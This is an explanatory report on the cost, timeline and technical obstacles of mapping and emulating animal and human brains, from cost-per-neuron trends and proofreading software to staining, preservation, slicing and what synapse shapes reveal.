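Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the first worm connectome, published in 1986, cost about $16,500 per neuron, and that recent larval zebrafish projects cost roughly $100 per neuron. Both figures are in 2025 dollars and cover the whole process, from preparing and slicing the tissue to imaging, reconstruction and proofreading. Mapping the worm's 300 or so neurons therefore cost about $5 million. People traced them by hand, and Asimov Press' *Barcoding Brains* reports that the work took more than ten years.

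The zebrafish figure is less certain because proofreading was unfinished when Zanichelli and colleagues published it. Schons puts the cost of one zebrafish project at more than $10 million since 2019. The project recorded the activity of 70,000 neurons before scanning the same fish, so it has cost at least $140 per recorded neuron. Some of that money paid for the recordings rather than the connectome, but the project's final cost will be higher.

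### Extending the trend

The two figures are 39 years apart, counting to 2025, and imply a steady rate of decline:

**annual decline = 1 − (100 ÷ 16,500)^(1/39) ≈ 12%**

At this rate, the cost per neuron halves every 5.3 years. A $1 billion budget for a mouse brain allows about $14 per neuron, and a $100 billion budget for a human brain allows about $1.16. The table shows when the cost would fall to those levels, and to the lower levels required by smaller budgets for a human brain. The dates are this report's calculations, not forecasts by Zanichelli and colleagues.

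| Brain and budget | Affordable cost per neuron | Halving every 5.3 years | Halving every 9 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse, $1 billion | $14 | 2040 | 2027 |
| Human, $100 billion | $1.16 | 2059 | 2030 |
| Human, $10 billion | $0.12 | 2077 | 2032 |
| Human, $1 billion | $0.01 | 2094 | 2035 |

The last column uses a much steeper trend. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), a three-page summary of the same team's work, shows the cost falling towards about $1 per neuron by 2030. To get there from $100 in 2025, the cost would have to halve every nine months, seven times as fast as before.

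The summary does not explain the steeper decline, which probably reflects the view, attributed by Schons to many experts, that software will soon do nearly all the proofreading. A line drawn from 1986 to 2025 can't show the effect of a change that has just begun. But the cost might also reach $1 per neuron first for fish or flies, whose neurons are small, which would not make a human brain affordable.

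The forecast date also depends on the budget. The summary uses $100 billion for a human brain, while Schons also considers $1 billion, or about one cent per neuron. On the slower trend, the smaller budget moves the date from 2059 to 2094.

The slower trend is also weak evidence about mammals. It compares a worm that people traced by hand with a fish that software mostly traced, and it treats all neurons as equally expensive, even though bigger ones cost more to image and proofread. The next table applies the same 12% annual decline to other estimates of the cost for a mouse brain.

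| Starting point | Cost of a mouse at the start | Reaches $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Zebrafish cost per neuron, 2025 | $7 billion | 2040 |
| Wellcome, low end, 2023 | $8 billion | 2039 |
| Wellcome, high end, 2023 | $22 billion | 2047 |
| $1,000 per mouse neuron, 2025 | $70 billion | 2057 |
| Fly cost scaled up by brain volume, 2025 | $87 billion | 2059 |

The $1,000 is Schons's figure for proofreading alone in rodents. It is probably too high for an average mouse neuron, for the same reason as the $400 estimate. The last row assumes that the fly's neurons cost $100 each, as Schons suggests, and that a cubic millimetre of mouse brain costs as much as one of fly brain. The second assumption is probably too pessimistic, since the fly's synapses are much more densely packed and many of its branches are finer. Wellcome's estimate is the best starting point because it is about a mouse. It gives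 a date between 2039 and 2047.

A trend through two points is also sensitive to each of them. If the zebrafish ends up costing $200 per neuron instead of $100, the date in the first row moves from 2040 to 2048.

### How much can software save?

In 2025, Michał Januszewski and colleagues at Google Research released PATHFINDER, a proofreading system. It joins the fragments from segmentation in many alternative ways. A second neural network, which processes a wider stretch of tissue, then scores how much each candidate resembles a real neuron. That network learned from thousands of neurons that people had already checked. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the system made proofreading 84 times as fast.

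Schons gives the resulting speed as 67,200 cubic micrometres an hour. If that means an hour of a person's time, as the comparison with manual proofreading suggests, a mouse brain would take about 7.4 million hours, or 3,700 person-years, which is 27 times less than Wellcome's 100,000. The reduction is smaller than 84-fold because Wellcome had assumed faster work than the manual speed used in the comparison.

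At the wages implied by Wellcome's estimate, the remaining proofreading would cost $260–780 million. This would bring the total for a mouse connectome to $1.3–1.9 billion, with segmentation, at $800 million, the largest item or close to it. Payne expects more efficient software to make segmentation 10 to 100 times cheaper. Even a tenfold saving would reduce the total to $0.5–1.2 billion. Methods that existed in 2025 could therefore be enough to produce a mouse connectome for $1 billion, about 15 years earlier than the long-run trend suggests.

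But the 84-fold gain came from unusually good images, which the researchers made by stripping thin layers from thicker slices with an ion beam and imaging each new surface with a multibeam microscope. Wellcome's imaging budget may not cover this method, and the gain would probably be smaller on ordinary slices with folds and gaps. Zanichelli and colleagues say the result still needs to be confirmed on other datasets and with other kinds of microscope.

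Another system, RoboEM, steers along a branch much as a self-driving car follows a road, and can continue past the point where segmentation broke off. Collins and colleagues report that its developers estimate the computing costs 400 times less than paying people for equally accurate work. RoboEM also repaired split errors 3.5 times as well as flood-filling networks, but it still made mistakes about as often as people did.

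A 400-fold saving would cut Wellcome's entire proofreading budget to $18–53 million, but only if RoboEM could handle every kind of error. If people still had to do a tenth of the work, proofreading would become less than ten times cheaper, however little the software cost.

Work on slices without an ion beam also seems to be progressing steadily. Zanichelli and colleagues report a fivefold gain in efficiency for one type of axon in a newer set of mouse hippocampus images. They suggest this could cut the cost of a cortical axon from $400 to about $80. In *From Pixels to Minds*, Jain and Lichtman (2026) also expect further progress in brain mapping to depend substantially on AI. Jain works at Google, which develops some of these AI tools, but the measured gains support their view.

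### What would a human brain cost?

A human brain has about 2,400 times the volume of a mouse brain. Scaling Wellcome's imaging cost by volume puts the cost of imaging a human brain at $480–720 billion. Segmentation would add about $190 billion, even after a tenfold saving. At PATHFINDER's speed, proofreading would take almost nine million person-years and cost at least $600 billion. The total would be at least $1.3 trillion, or 13 times the $100 billion budget.

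Expansion microscopy could make imaging much cheaper. The LessWrong post on whole-brain emulation puts the cost of imaging a human brain this way at roughly $4 billion. One microscope using LICONN, the method used to trace neurons in expanded mouse tissue, would take about 890,000 years to do this. The Allen Institute's fast light-sheet microscope records voxels 56 times as quickly, which would reduce the time to about 16,000 years. A project with 16,000 of these microscopes could finish in a year, and at about $250,000 each they would cost $4 billion in total. The post also estimates that a scan on this scale would take 1,500 to 4,000 workers, comparable to a single large factory.

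This estimate relies on a microscope that is not yet sharp enough, and it covers only one round of staining and imaging. Each further round, for instance to map more proteins, would raise the cost proportionally. If the approach works, though, the cost of a human connectome will depend mainly on how much work people still have to do. Even at $10 an hour, proofreading a human brain at PATHFINDER's speed would cost about $180 billion.

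Schons assumes that software will take over nearly all of this work and estimates that a first human connectome would cost about $100 billion. Later ones would cost tens of billions, because the microscopes would already be paid for. For a mouse, the estimates are in the low hundreds of millions for the first connectome and tens of millions for each later one. The human estimates are the mouse estimates multiplied by about 1,000. Multiplying by the ratio of brain volumes instead would more than double the human estimates.

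### Could barcoded neurons replace proofreading?

In December 2024 Payne predicted a mouse connectome within five years, at a hundredth of the cost or less, which would be roughly $80–220 million. Imaging would cost a tenth as much as with electron microscopes, because light microscopes are cheaper. Payne also expects PRISM's protein codes to help the software correct its mistakes.

Wellcome estimates that proofreading would cost $7–21 billion. At the top of that range, proofreading would have to become more than 100 times cheaper to meet Payne's target, even after the expected savings on imaging and segmentation. The improvement measured so far is an eightfold gain in tracing distance. If proofreading time fell by the same factor, the cost would drop to $0.9–2.6 billion.

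The codes also have to reach nearly every neuron. Zanichelli and colleagues mention a virus that spreads through the bloodstream and reaches 5% to 20% of brain cells. Neurons without codes would still need ordinary tracing, so PRISM may work best alongside software such as PATHFINDER.

E11 Bio plans to image about ten times as much tissue each year. Starting from the hundredth of a cubic millimetre it published in 2025, it would reach a full cubic millimetre in 2027 and a whole mouse brain in about 2030. The 2027 target makes the forecast easy to check early.

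### Storing the images

Collins and colleagues put the price of hard-disk storage at about $11 per terabyte in 2023. The table applies that price to each brain at two resolutions. The 18-nanometre rows use one byte per voxel, and the 10-nanometre rows use the two bytes that Zanichelli and colleagues assume.

| Brain and voxel size | Raw data | Cost of disks | Cost after 128-fold compression |
|---|---|---|---|
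| Mouse, 18 nm | 86 petabytes | $0.9 million | $7,400 |
| Mouse, 10 nm | 1,000 petabytes | $11 million | $86,000 |
| Human, 18 nm | 206,000 petabytes | $2.3 billion | $18 million |
| Human, 10 nm | 2.4 million petabytes | $26 billion | $206 million |

Disks to store a mouse brain scan would cost very little compared with proofreading. For a human brain scanned at 18 nanometres, each $10 increase in the price per terabyte would add about $2 billion, and backup copies would add more. Without compression, a 10-nanometre scan of a human brain would fill about 15% of the world's digital storage, which Zanichelli and colleagues put at around 16 million petabytes in 2025.

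Payne puts the cost of keeping a mouse brain's raw images in the cloud much higher, at more than $1 billion. Disks for Wellcome's 500 petabytes would cost only about $5.5 million. Much of the difference is probably because cloud companies charge every month, and their fees also pay for buildings, electricity, staff and backups. At $20 per terabyte per month, for example, storing 500 petabytes would cost $1 billion after a little over eight years.

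The last column of the table uses 128-fold compression, the best result that Li and colleagues achieved in 2024 on electron microscope images without making segmentation significantly worse. Compression would also make the images easier to move. Scanning a human brain in a year with 10-nanometre voxels would produce about 600 terabits per second, which compression would cut to about 5. Google has demonstrated 13,000 terabits per second inside a data centre, so even the uncompressed stream looks manageable if the computers are next to the microscopes.

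Heavy compression is riskier for an emulation than for a wiring diagram. Li and colleagues tested whether software could still trace the neurons, not whether the images kept every detail that might affect how a neuron behaves. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore expect early projects to keep enough raw data to show structures inside cells, such as the sacs that hold neurotransmitters at a synapse. If the microscope or an ion beam has destroyed the tissue, it can't be imaged again to recover detail lost in compression.

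## In what order would animal and human brains be scanned?

After the fruit fly's, the next whole brains to be scanned and traced will probably be a zebrafish larva's, then a mouse's, then a human's. By late 2026 researchers had finished connectomes of a worm and of both sexes of the fruit fly, but not of a mouse. If imaging speed alone determined the timing and every project used the same number of microscopes, a human scan would follow a mouse scan by 16 to 30 years. If the human project used a hundred times as many microscopes as the mouse project, the gap would be 6 to 12 years.

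### The roadmap's five steps

Sandberg and Bostrom divide the work into two phases. In the first, researchers develop their methods on small samples and find out how much detail a model needs. The second begins once they have an automated pipeline that turns tissue into a working model of it with little human help. The main task is then to run larger brains through the pipeline.

| Step | What an emulation would test | Scanning by late 2026 |
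|---|---|---|
| Worm-like animal with a fixed set of neurons | Whether the pipeline works on a whole, simple animal | Done (1986) |
| Insect or snail that can learn | Whether the model behaves appropriately and keeps trained responses | Done for the fruit fly |
| Mouse or rat | Whether the methods can handle a mammal's brain | About 1/500 of a mouse brain |
| Large mammal | How well individuality, memory and skills survive, and whether the process is safe | No whole brain |
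| Human | Whether a person can interact with the result | About a millionth of a brain |

The middle column describes emulations, and a scan alone passes none of those tests. A scan can precede an emulation by decades. The worm's wiring diagram is 40 years old, yet in 2025 Zanichelli and colleagues could report only that worm models reproduce specific behaviours.

The second step includes the most informative test. Researchers could train an insect, for instance to associate a smell with sugar, then scan its brain and see whether the emulation approaches the smell. If it did, the scan must have captured the memory. Otherwise, either the scan missed something or the model was wrong, and the researchers would have to find out which. A worm is less useful for this test because every adult has the same neurons in much the same arrangement, so a model could do well without capturing anything particular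 to one worm.

Sandberg and Bostrom did not insist on the order, and thought researchers might skip the worm, whose neurons are so small that few people had managed to record from them. Animals with larger neurons are easier to study, but fewer labs work on them. Freshwater snails and fruit flies looked like good compromises, with well-described brains and enough researchers who would want the data. In 2008 they saw no obstacle to trying to emulate an invertebrate right away.

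Zanichelli and colleagues also propose starting with small animals. They would collect wiring, activity and chemical data from the same individual worms, fish larvae and flies, to learn which details matter before anyone pays to scan a mammal's brain. They add that a working emulation of a small animal would help justify the cost of a large one.

### The wait between two species

A lab that can scan one brain in a year needs eight times the imaging speed to scan a brain eight times as large in the same time. That takes three doublings of speed. In general:

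**wait = doubling time × log₂(volume of larger brain ÷ volume of smaller brain)**

A mouse brain has about 6,250 times the volume of a fly brain, or 12.6 doublings. A human brain has about 2,400 times the volume of a mouse brain, or 11.2 doublings. The speed of a single microscope has doubled every 1.4 to 2.7 years since 2008, depending on which instruments one compares, so the table uses both figures.

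| Step | Doublings | Wait if speed doubles every 1.4 years | Wait if speed doubles every 2.7 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fly to mouse | 12.6 | 18 years | 34 years |
| Mouse to human | 11.2 | 16 years | 30 years |
| Mouse to human, 10 times the microscopes | 7.9 | 11 years | 21 years |
| Mouse to human, 100 times the microscopes | 4.6 | 6 years | 12 years |
| Mouse to human, 1,000 times the microscopes | 1.3 | 2 years | 3 years |

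Brain volume grows by a larger factor from fly to mouse than from mouse to human. A lab that learned to scan a mouse brain in the time it once took to scan a fly brain would therefore have achieved more than half the doublings in speed needed to scan a human brain in that time.

The formula underestimates the one interval that has already passed. A fly brain has 13 to 40 times the volume of a worm, or four to five doublings, so an adult fly should have followed the worm by 5 to 14 years. The images came 32 years later and the connectome 38 years later. One reason is that tracing the worm by hand had taken over ten years, and a fly has more than 400 times as many neurons, so nobody could have traced a fly that way, however fast the microscopes were. The intervals in the table are therefore closer to minimum waits, which apply only if slicing, tracing and funding keep up with imaging.

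### The roadmap's intervals are for computers

Sandberg and Bostrom's intervals between species depend on when computers could run each emulation, not on when microscopes could scan each brain. They assumed that the computing power required grows with the number of synapses, and applied two trends from their appendix on computing. Computing power per dollar rose tenfold every 6.4 years for ordinary computers and every 3.7 years for supercomputers.

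| Animal | Synapses compared with a human | Years before a human, ordinary computers | Years before a human, supercomputers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macaque | 14% | 5.4 | 3.2 |
| Cat | 3% | 9.7 | 5.6 |
| Rat | 0.26% | 16 | 9.6 |
| Mouse | 0.1% | 19 | 11 |

If both trends held, computers would take 11 to 19 years to progress from a mouse brain to a human brain, while microscopes would take 16 to 30 years. Computers would take less time partly because computing power was doubling every 1.1 to 1.9 years by these trends, somewhat faster than microscope speed. The required increase is also smaller for computing, because a human has about 1,000 times as many synapses as a mouse but 2,400 times the brain volume.

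### Buying a shorter wait

A project could buy more microscopes instead of waiting for faster ones. Dividing the ratio of brain volumes by the factor by which the number of microscopes increases accounts for this in the formula. With 2,400 times as many microscopes, a human scan would take no longer than a mouse scan and could start immediately. Wellcome's plan for a mouse brain used 20 microscopes for five years, so the same plan for a human brain would need 48,000.

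The cost trend gives a similar result. If cost per neuron follows the slow trend, a human connectome would become affordable 54 years after a mouse connectome if the budget stayed at $1 billion, but 19 years after if the budget rose to $100 billion.

Sandberg and Bostrom point out that money helps with some bottlenecks much more than others. Investors can buy more microscopes or computers fairly easily, but funding a better understanding of neurons is slower and less certain. They also consider the case where large investors arrive late, after researchers have solved the basic problems on a small scale. Nearly all the new money could then go into scaling up, and the time between scanning one species and the next would be shortest.

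### Why large mammals might be skipped

A macaque has about 14% as many synapses as a human. If its brain volume were in the same proportion, a macaque scan would come only 4 to 8 years before a human one, and a project could avoid that wait by buying seven times as many microscopes. The macaque scan would also cost about a seventh as much, so if a human scan cost $100 billion, scanning a macaque first would cost about $14 billion.

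Sandberg and Bostrom included a large mammal mainly to see whether memory and skills survive emulation and to look for dangers before anyone emulates a person. Those are strong reasons to emulate a large mammal, but weaker reasons to scan one just for a wiring diagram, since a mouse scan would already have shown that the methods work on a mammal.

Current funding plans leave a gap between mouse and human brains. The main American programme, BRAIN CONNECTS, aims for a complete wiring diagram of the mouse brain and a lower-resolution one of the human brain, according to the NIH BRAIN Initiative's *How a Cubic Millimeter of Brain Can Change Neuroscience*. NINDS describes the programme's work on other primates as mapping the fibres that connect brain regions rather than individual synapses. The Allen Institute in Seattle plans to reconstruct only the motor circuits in monkeys. It also has a separate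 project to map axons in larger brains, with the whole human brain as the ultimate goal.

### What researchers have finished

Teams have worked on several brains at once, so the record is less orderly than the roadmap's list.

| Specimen | Published | Size | Time or labour | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm, nervous system | 1986 | 302 neurons | Over ten years of tracing | Complete |
| Fruit fly larva, brain | 2023 | About 3,000 neurons | Over ten years | Complete |
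| Human cortex, fragment | 2024 | 1 mm³, 57,000 cells | 326 days of imaging | Traced by software; people checked some neurons |
| Adult female fly, brain | 2024 | 139,255 neurons | Five years of proofreading | Neurons proofread; many fine twigs unattached |
| Mouse visual cortex, fragment | 2025 | 1 mm³, over 200,000 cells | Over seven years | Proofreading unfinished at publication |
| Male fly, brain and nerve cord | 2026 | 166,700 neurons | 44 person-years | Complete |
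| Zebrafish larva, brain | Not yet | At least 70,000 neurons | Since 2019 for one project | Traced by software; proofreading under way in 2025 |

The most recent connectome is of a male fly's central nervous system. MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026) calls it the largest whole-brain connectome to date. It is also the first to include a fly's brain and nerve cord joined by an intact neck. Researchers can therefore follow a signal from the eyes to the legs, which makes it more useful for emulation than a connectome of the brain alone. Janelia Research Campus' *Male CNS Connectome* describes it as fully proofread and annotated.

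Reconstructing the male fly's neurons took 44 person-years, or about half an hour per neuron at 2,000 hours a year. Wellcome's estimate for a mouse was 100,000 person-years, nearly 2,300 times as much, which is roughly the ratio of a human brain's volume to a mouse's. If Google's proofreading software performs as well on a whole mouse brain as it has in tests, the mouse would take about 3,700 person-years, some 80 times as much as the fly.

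Researchers also do not always move on to a bigger animal once they have finished a smaller one. FlyWire, the project behind the female fly connectome, began proofreading in 2019 and published in October 2024. The next connectome to come out was of a male adult fly, before any of a whole mouse brain. By comparing the two flies, the team found that about 12% of neurons in the male brain are wired differently from the female's.

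The roadmap's list omits zebrafish and goes straight from invertebrates to mammals. A zebrafish larva is a vertebrate with roughly as many brain neurons as a fly, and it is transparent enough for researchers to record most of its brain activity before they scan it. By 2025 several teams had imaged and segmented whole larval brains. In September 2026 Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* still described work on fish and mice as ongoing.

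The two cubic-millimetre pieces of cortex show that species matters little when imaging a fragment. The human piece was published a year before the mouse piece. Peng reports in the *Harvard Crimson* that surgeons had removed the human piece from a 45-year-old patient with epilepsy, and that the Harvard lab had been working with Google for almost ten years. A cubic millimetre of human brain costs about as much to image as one of mouse brain but yields fewer neurons, since the mouse piece contains more than three times as many cells.

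The mouse piece came from the MICrONS project, which recorded the mouse's brain activity while it watched short videos and then scanned the same tissue. More than 150 scientists worked on it, according to NIH's *Scientists map unprecedented detail of connections and visual perception*, and they found 523 million synapses. The broadcaster KION reports that Nuno Maçarico da Costa's team at the Allen Institute had to be ready to stop the slicing machine at any moment, because losing more than one slice in a row would have meant starting again. A whole mouse brain would need hundreds of thousands of slices.

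### Mouse projects in late 2026

As far as published plans show, no project is yet imaging a whole mouse brain finely enough to trace every neuron. The largest efforts aim to image 10 cubic millimetres, about 2% of the brain, as a trial.

BRAIN CONNECTS, which started in 2023, divided $150 million among 11 projects. One of the largest, at Harvard, has $30 million from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and $3 million from Harvard and Princeton (Harvard University, 2023). The team chose the hippocampal formation, a region important for memory and navigation. Google Research agreed to supply computing and analysis without taking any NIH money.

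The project then lost its federal funding in 2025, when the Trump administration cancelled two Harvard-led grants among the billions of dollars it withdrew from the university, according to The Transmitter's *Multisite connectome teams lose federal funding as result of Harvard cuts*. Harvard and Princeton were already building the microscopes. Ila Fiete, an investigator on the project, had expected the trial to show that the methods could soon scale to a whole mouse brain. Harvard offered to cover up to 80% of lost funding until June 2026, and the team looked into moving the grant to another institution. An undated copy of an NIH grant record, *Center creating ultra-detailed mouse brain wiring maps*, lists a centre in Cambridge as active. The funding may have returned, or the copy may predate the cancellation.

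In a separate trial, the Allen Institute plans to image one hemisphere of a mouse brain at a resolution of 120 nanometres, which is too coarse to show the thinnest axons, and up to 10 cubic millimetres of it in much finer detail. The team will then judge whether the same equipment could image a whole brain. E11 Bio plans to move faster, reaching a whole mouse brain in about 2030.

Even after a successful trial, a 50-fold increase in volume, or 5.6 doublings, would remain to be achieved. That would take 8 to 15 years with the same number of microscopes, but imaging could start immediately with 50 times as many.

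Researchers close to the work think mapping a whole mouse brain is feasible. In University of Vermont's *Bock Comments on 3D Mouse Brain Map in New York Times Article*, Davi Bock calls it "totally doable" and worth doing, though his own plans are for smaller projects. But Forrest Collman of the Allen Institute told Zimmer (2025) of the *New York Times* that mapping a human brain felt "outside the range of what is possible" for now.

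### How much warning would animals give?

Sandberg and Bostrom argue that the order matters to people outside neuroscience, because society could learn from animal emulations that human ones are coming. How much warning society gets depends on which capability matures last: scanning brains, interpreting the scans, or simulating the result.

If computing power is the last requirement to be met, researchers will already have the scans and know how to turn them into models. They will emulate an insect brain first, then a mouse brain, then those of larger animals as computers improve, and everyone will be able to see the progress. By the roadmap's figures, a mouse brain would be emulated 11 to 19 years before a human brain.

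If interpreting the scans is the last problem solved, there may be almost no warning before a human brain is emulated. Suppose researchers had scanned the brains of a fly, a mouse and a human but could not work out from the images how strongly each synapse acts. Once someone solved that problem, a small team might use the existing scans and computers to go from emulating a fly brain to emulating a human one in a short time. Sandberg and Bostrom call this a surprise scenario. They expect the same if sufficient microscope resolution or a good enough model of how neurons work comes last.

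Slow scanning is an intermediate case. Animal brains would be scanned before human brains, but the gap between them would depend on spending. A government or company that decided to hurry could cut it from decades to a few years. Sandberg and Bostrom note that this would give funders more influence over the timing.

In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom thought computing power and funding for large scanning facilities were most likely to hold back large emulations. Computing power now looks less likely to be the last obstacle. Zanichelli and colleagues report simulations on large clusters of graphics processors that approach the scale of a human brain, although with much simplified neurons. They still regard inferring a neuron's function from its structure as an unsolved problem. The main candidates for the last obstacle are therefore scanning speed and interpretation of the scans.

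The warning signs depend on which of these comes last. A rushed scanning programme would be hard to hide, since even a plan as modest as Wellcome's would need tens of thousands of microscopes, and people to run them, to scan a human brain. But a breakthrough in interpretation could happen in one lab working on flies. If human scans already existed by then, they would have been the warning, and a mouse emulation might come too late to add much.

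## Which assumptions could make a forecast fail?

A forecast based on microscope speed can be right about the imaging and still be wrong about when a useful scan will exist. Problems with staining, cutting or funding would mostly delay the scan. The bigger risk is that the scan arrives on time but does not show how the neurons behave, so it provides a wiring diagram but cannot be used to build an emulation.

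| Assumption | Evidence so far | If it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Technicians can preserve and stain a whole large brain | Good for mice; for pigs, good preservation in the samples checked | Delay, and badly preserved brains are useless |
| They can cut it up without losing thin axons | Good for a fly brain and for cubic-millimetre pieces | Delay |
| Images show how neurons and synapses behave | Mixed | Useless for emulation without extra molecular data |
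| A model can leave out the finest detail | Untested | Useless for emulation, or a long delay |
| A model can leave out the brain's activity at death | Indirect, from patients | Useless for emulation |
| Progress continues at its past rate | Mixed | Delay |

### Staining a brain all the way through

The heavy metals that make membranes visible have to soak into the brain from the outside. A mouse brain is about a centimetre across, and in 2022 *In situ X-ray-assisted electron microscopy staining for large biological samples* still described the lack of a reliable method for staining samples thicker than a millimetre as an obstacle.

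Song, Feng and Helmstaedter (2023), in *High-contrast en bloc staining of mouse whole-brain and human brain samples*, largely removed that obstacle for mice. Leaving the tissue in osmium for days instead of hours let the stain reach the centre, but cells near the surface, including those of the cortex, began to lose their contents. Cooling the solution to 4°C prevented this. Large samples also cracked during a later step in water, until the team added another long soak in osmium to strengthen them. X-ray scans were an unreliable check, because some samples that looked evenly stained had faint or damaged membranes under an electron microscope.

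Song and colleagues stained four half-brains and two whole brains. They imaged a block from the centre of one half-brain and traced 20 randomly chosen axons through it. The average distance between tracing errors was similar to that in a small piece of brain stained by the older method, and software also did about equally well on both. This is good evidence about typical tissue, but 20 axons from one region are too few to reveal rare flaws. Elsewhere, they found that larger blood vessels had pulled away from the tissue around them. They also found occasional tiny cracks in deep regions full of insulated axons, where a single crack could cut many long-distance connections.

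Technicians cannot stain a whole human brain just by soaking it for longer than a mouse brain, because soaking time rises roughly with the square of the thickness. A human brain is about 13 times as wide, so a step that takes six days in a mouse brain would take about three years. The outer tissue would probably fall apart long before the stain reached the middle. Even antifreeze took about nine months to spread uniformly through whole human brains, as Garrood, Keberle and colleagues (2026) found in *Cryopreservation of aldehyde-fixed whole brains*.

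If a whole brain can't be stained evenly, the obvious solution is to cut it into pieces first. Song and colleagues evenly stained a 12-cubic-millimetre block of human cortex and cut 2,733 thin slices from its centre. A whole human brain would make about 100,000 blocks of that size, or 2,400 the size of a mouse brain. Expansion microscopy has the same problem because the gel and dyes also have to soak in, and the LICONN team sliced its mouse brains first too. If staining large pieces fails, a project can use smaller ones, but axons would then cross more cuts.

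### Preserving a human brain in time

A brain has to be preserved before it can be stained, and preservation works very well for laboratory animals. Song and colleagues began rinsing each mouse's blood vessels less than 30 seconds after cutting its diaphragm, and followed with fixative about 90 seconds later.

The best evidence that large brains can be preserved comes from a prize for preserving the synaptic connections across a whole large mammal's brain in a way that could last for centuries. 21st Century Medicine won it with a pig brain, according to the Brain Preservation Foundation's *A technology designed to preserve synapses across the whole brain*. Its scientists pumped aldehydes through the blood vessels to fix the tissue in place, slowly added antifreeze, and then cooled the brain until it became glassy without forming ice. The judges, Kenneth Hayworth and the neuroscientist Sebastian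 Seung, traced neurons through three-dimensional images of samples from randomly chosen regions, with voxels of 8 or 16 nanometres. Random samples would probably have revealed damage to large parts of the brain, but small damaged patches could have been missed.

The procedure began while the pig was still alive, which the law does not allow for people. *Independent verification by the Brain Preservation Foundation*, a post by the founder of the preservation company Nectome, describes nine years of work to adapt the procedure for use after death. Experiments on rats suggested that preservation has to begin within about 12 minutes of the heart stopping. Hoodline's *Portland brain freezing startup plots leap from pig to people* (2026) reports similar limits for pigs, with clean results under about 14 minutes and clear cell damage at close to 18.

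Nectome's founder started one human preservation about 90 minutes after death. Parts of the brain received no fixative, and Hayworth judged that neurons couldn't be traced even in a part that received it. The company's account of this failure is more credible because it sells preservation and has an interest in reporting success. It may still be possible to meet the time limit when a death is planned, since the surgery on one pig took four and a half minutes.

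Freezing a brain without aldehydes causes a different problem, which is that the tissue shrinks. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025) explains that the antifreeze draws water out, and that the shrinkage has made it hard for researchers to tell whether the connections survive. *Honey, I shrunk the brain* describes samples from one human brain treated this way about three hours after legal death. Synapses were still recognisable in the severely shrunken tissue, but recognising a synapse is much easier than following its axon back to the right cell.

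Poor preservation need not delay the first human scan, because a lab could wait for one well-preserved donor. It matters much more to people who hope a future scanner will read a brain already in storage. The three human brains that Garrood and colleagues used to time the antifreeze came from people who had been dead for 46 to 117 hours. That is hundreds of times longer than Nectome's standard allows for tracing, though the brains may be useful for other research.

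### Losing slices and joining blocks

The team that imaged the fly brain failed to image 12 of its 7,062 slices, or about 0.17%. We can apply the same loss rate to larger brains if we assume slices 40 nanometres thick and 3×3 millimetres across, the largest size that the machines discussed earlier cut reliably.

| Brain | Slices | Slices lost | Places where two neighbours are lost |
|---|---|---|---|
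| Mouse | 1.4 million | 2,400 | 4 |
| Human | 3.3 billion | 5.7 million | 9,600 |

The last column assumes that losses are random. Real losses probably cluster, because a worn knife or a badly hardened patch of resin can spoil several slices in a row, so wide gaps would be more common than the column shows. The team that sliced a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex would have started again after such a gap, but a human project could not start again with the same brain.

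Damage at the edges of the blocks may be a greater danger than missing slices. Sandberg and Bostrom reported that one microscope with a built-in knife damaged a strip up to 5 micrometres wide between neighbouring columns of tissue, and they suspected such edges would become the main source of lost data. They expected software to line up the two sides if the gap was narrow compared with the distance over which the tissue looks much the same. That should work for a thick dendrite, but 5 micrometres is 100 times the width of the thinnest axons, which can bend and pass many similar neighbours within the gap.

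An axon that runs straight for 10 centimetres through 3-millimetre blocks crosses about 33 edges. If tracers matched it correctly 99% of the time at each edge, they would have a 72% chance of following it to the end. At 99.9%, the chance would be 97%. Hayworth's heated knife made cuts that were much easier to trace across than a 5-micrometre gap, since people could follow the finest branches across them, but the tests used small samples.

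Sandberg and Bostrom suggest filling large holes with made-up neurons, based on the statistics of intact tissue, so that the network as a whole still works. This might be acceptable in a model of a typical mouse, but in an emulation of a particular person it would replace some of that person's connections with guesses.

### Cutting tissue that has been swollen

Swelling the tissue 16-fold in every direction, as the LICONN team did, would turn a mouse brain into about 2 litres of gel and a human brain into nearly 5 cubic metres. The human brain would have to be cut up, and Collins and colleagues found no reliable way to do that.

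Cutting the tissue after expansion is better for tracing axons than cutting it before, provided that the knife does no more damage to soft gel than to firm tissue. If a knife destroys 5 micrometres of tissue before expansion, that length of axon is lost and the gap grows to 80 micrometres in the gel. If it destroys 5 micrometres of gel after expansion, only about 0.3 micrometres of brain is lost. The VIPS method, which dissolves each layer with ultraviolet light after imaging it, avoids most cuts within a block, but technicians would still have to divide a human brain into blocks.

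If cutting proves harder than expected, a human scan would have to wait for better knives, gels or software. A few lost slices would do little harm, as the fly connectome shows. PRISM's protein codes could help match axons across damaged edges in mice, but not in a human brain that is already preserved.

### What the shape of a synapse reveals

Emulating a brain requires knowing what each connection does as well as where it is, and electron microscope images contain some clues about this. Sandberg and Bostrom explain that a synapse with a thick dark patch on its receiving side usually excites the next neuron, while one with a thin patch appears to inhibit it. On the sending side, small clear sacs mostly hold common neurotransmitters such as glutamate, and larger sacs with dark centres hold chemicals such as dopamine, serotonin or neuropeptides. The images do not show which of these chemicals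 a particular sac contains.

Strength is harder to read, because the geometry of two neurons does not reliably predict how strongly one affects the other, and some synapses look completely misleading. Measuring the dark patch should still give some information about strength, since the patch probably changes in size, curvature and shape when repeated use strengthens a synapse for a long time.

At a silent synapse, the sending neuron can release glutamate normally, but the receiving membrane lacks AMPA receptors, the proteins that would let in current in response, so the signal has little or no effect. Stimulation can later switch the synapse on. Silent synapses look the same as working ones in electron micrographs, and Sandberg and Bostrom took this as evidence that such images cannot reveal function by themselves. Anyone who estimated strength from appearance would give a silent synapse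 the strength of a working one, and sharper images of the membranes would not correct the mistake.

A neuron's own behaviour is also only partly visible in a scan. It depends on ion channels, proteins that let charged atoms through the membrane, and humans have at least 143 genes for the voltage-sensitive family alone. Modellers have found that quite different mixtures of channels can produce the same activity, but the mixtures that work are rare and isolated from one another, so a model still needs fairly precise values for every channel. The cell's shape is an unreliable guide to its behaviour. For one large type of cortical neuron, some studies found a link between shape and firing pattern and others did not.

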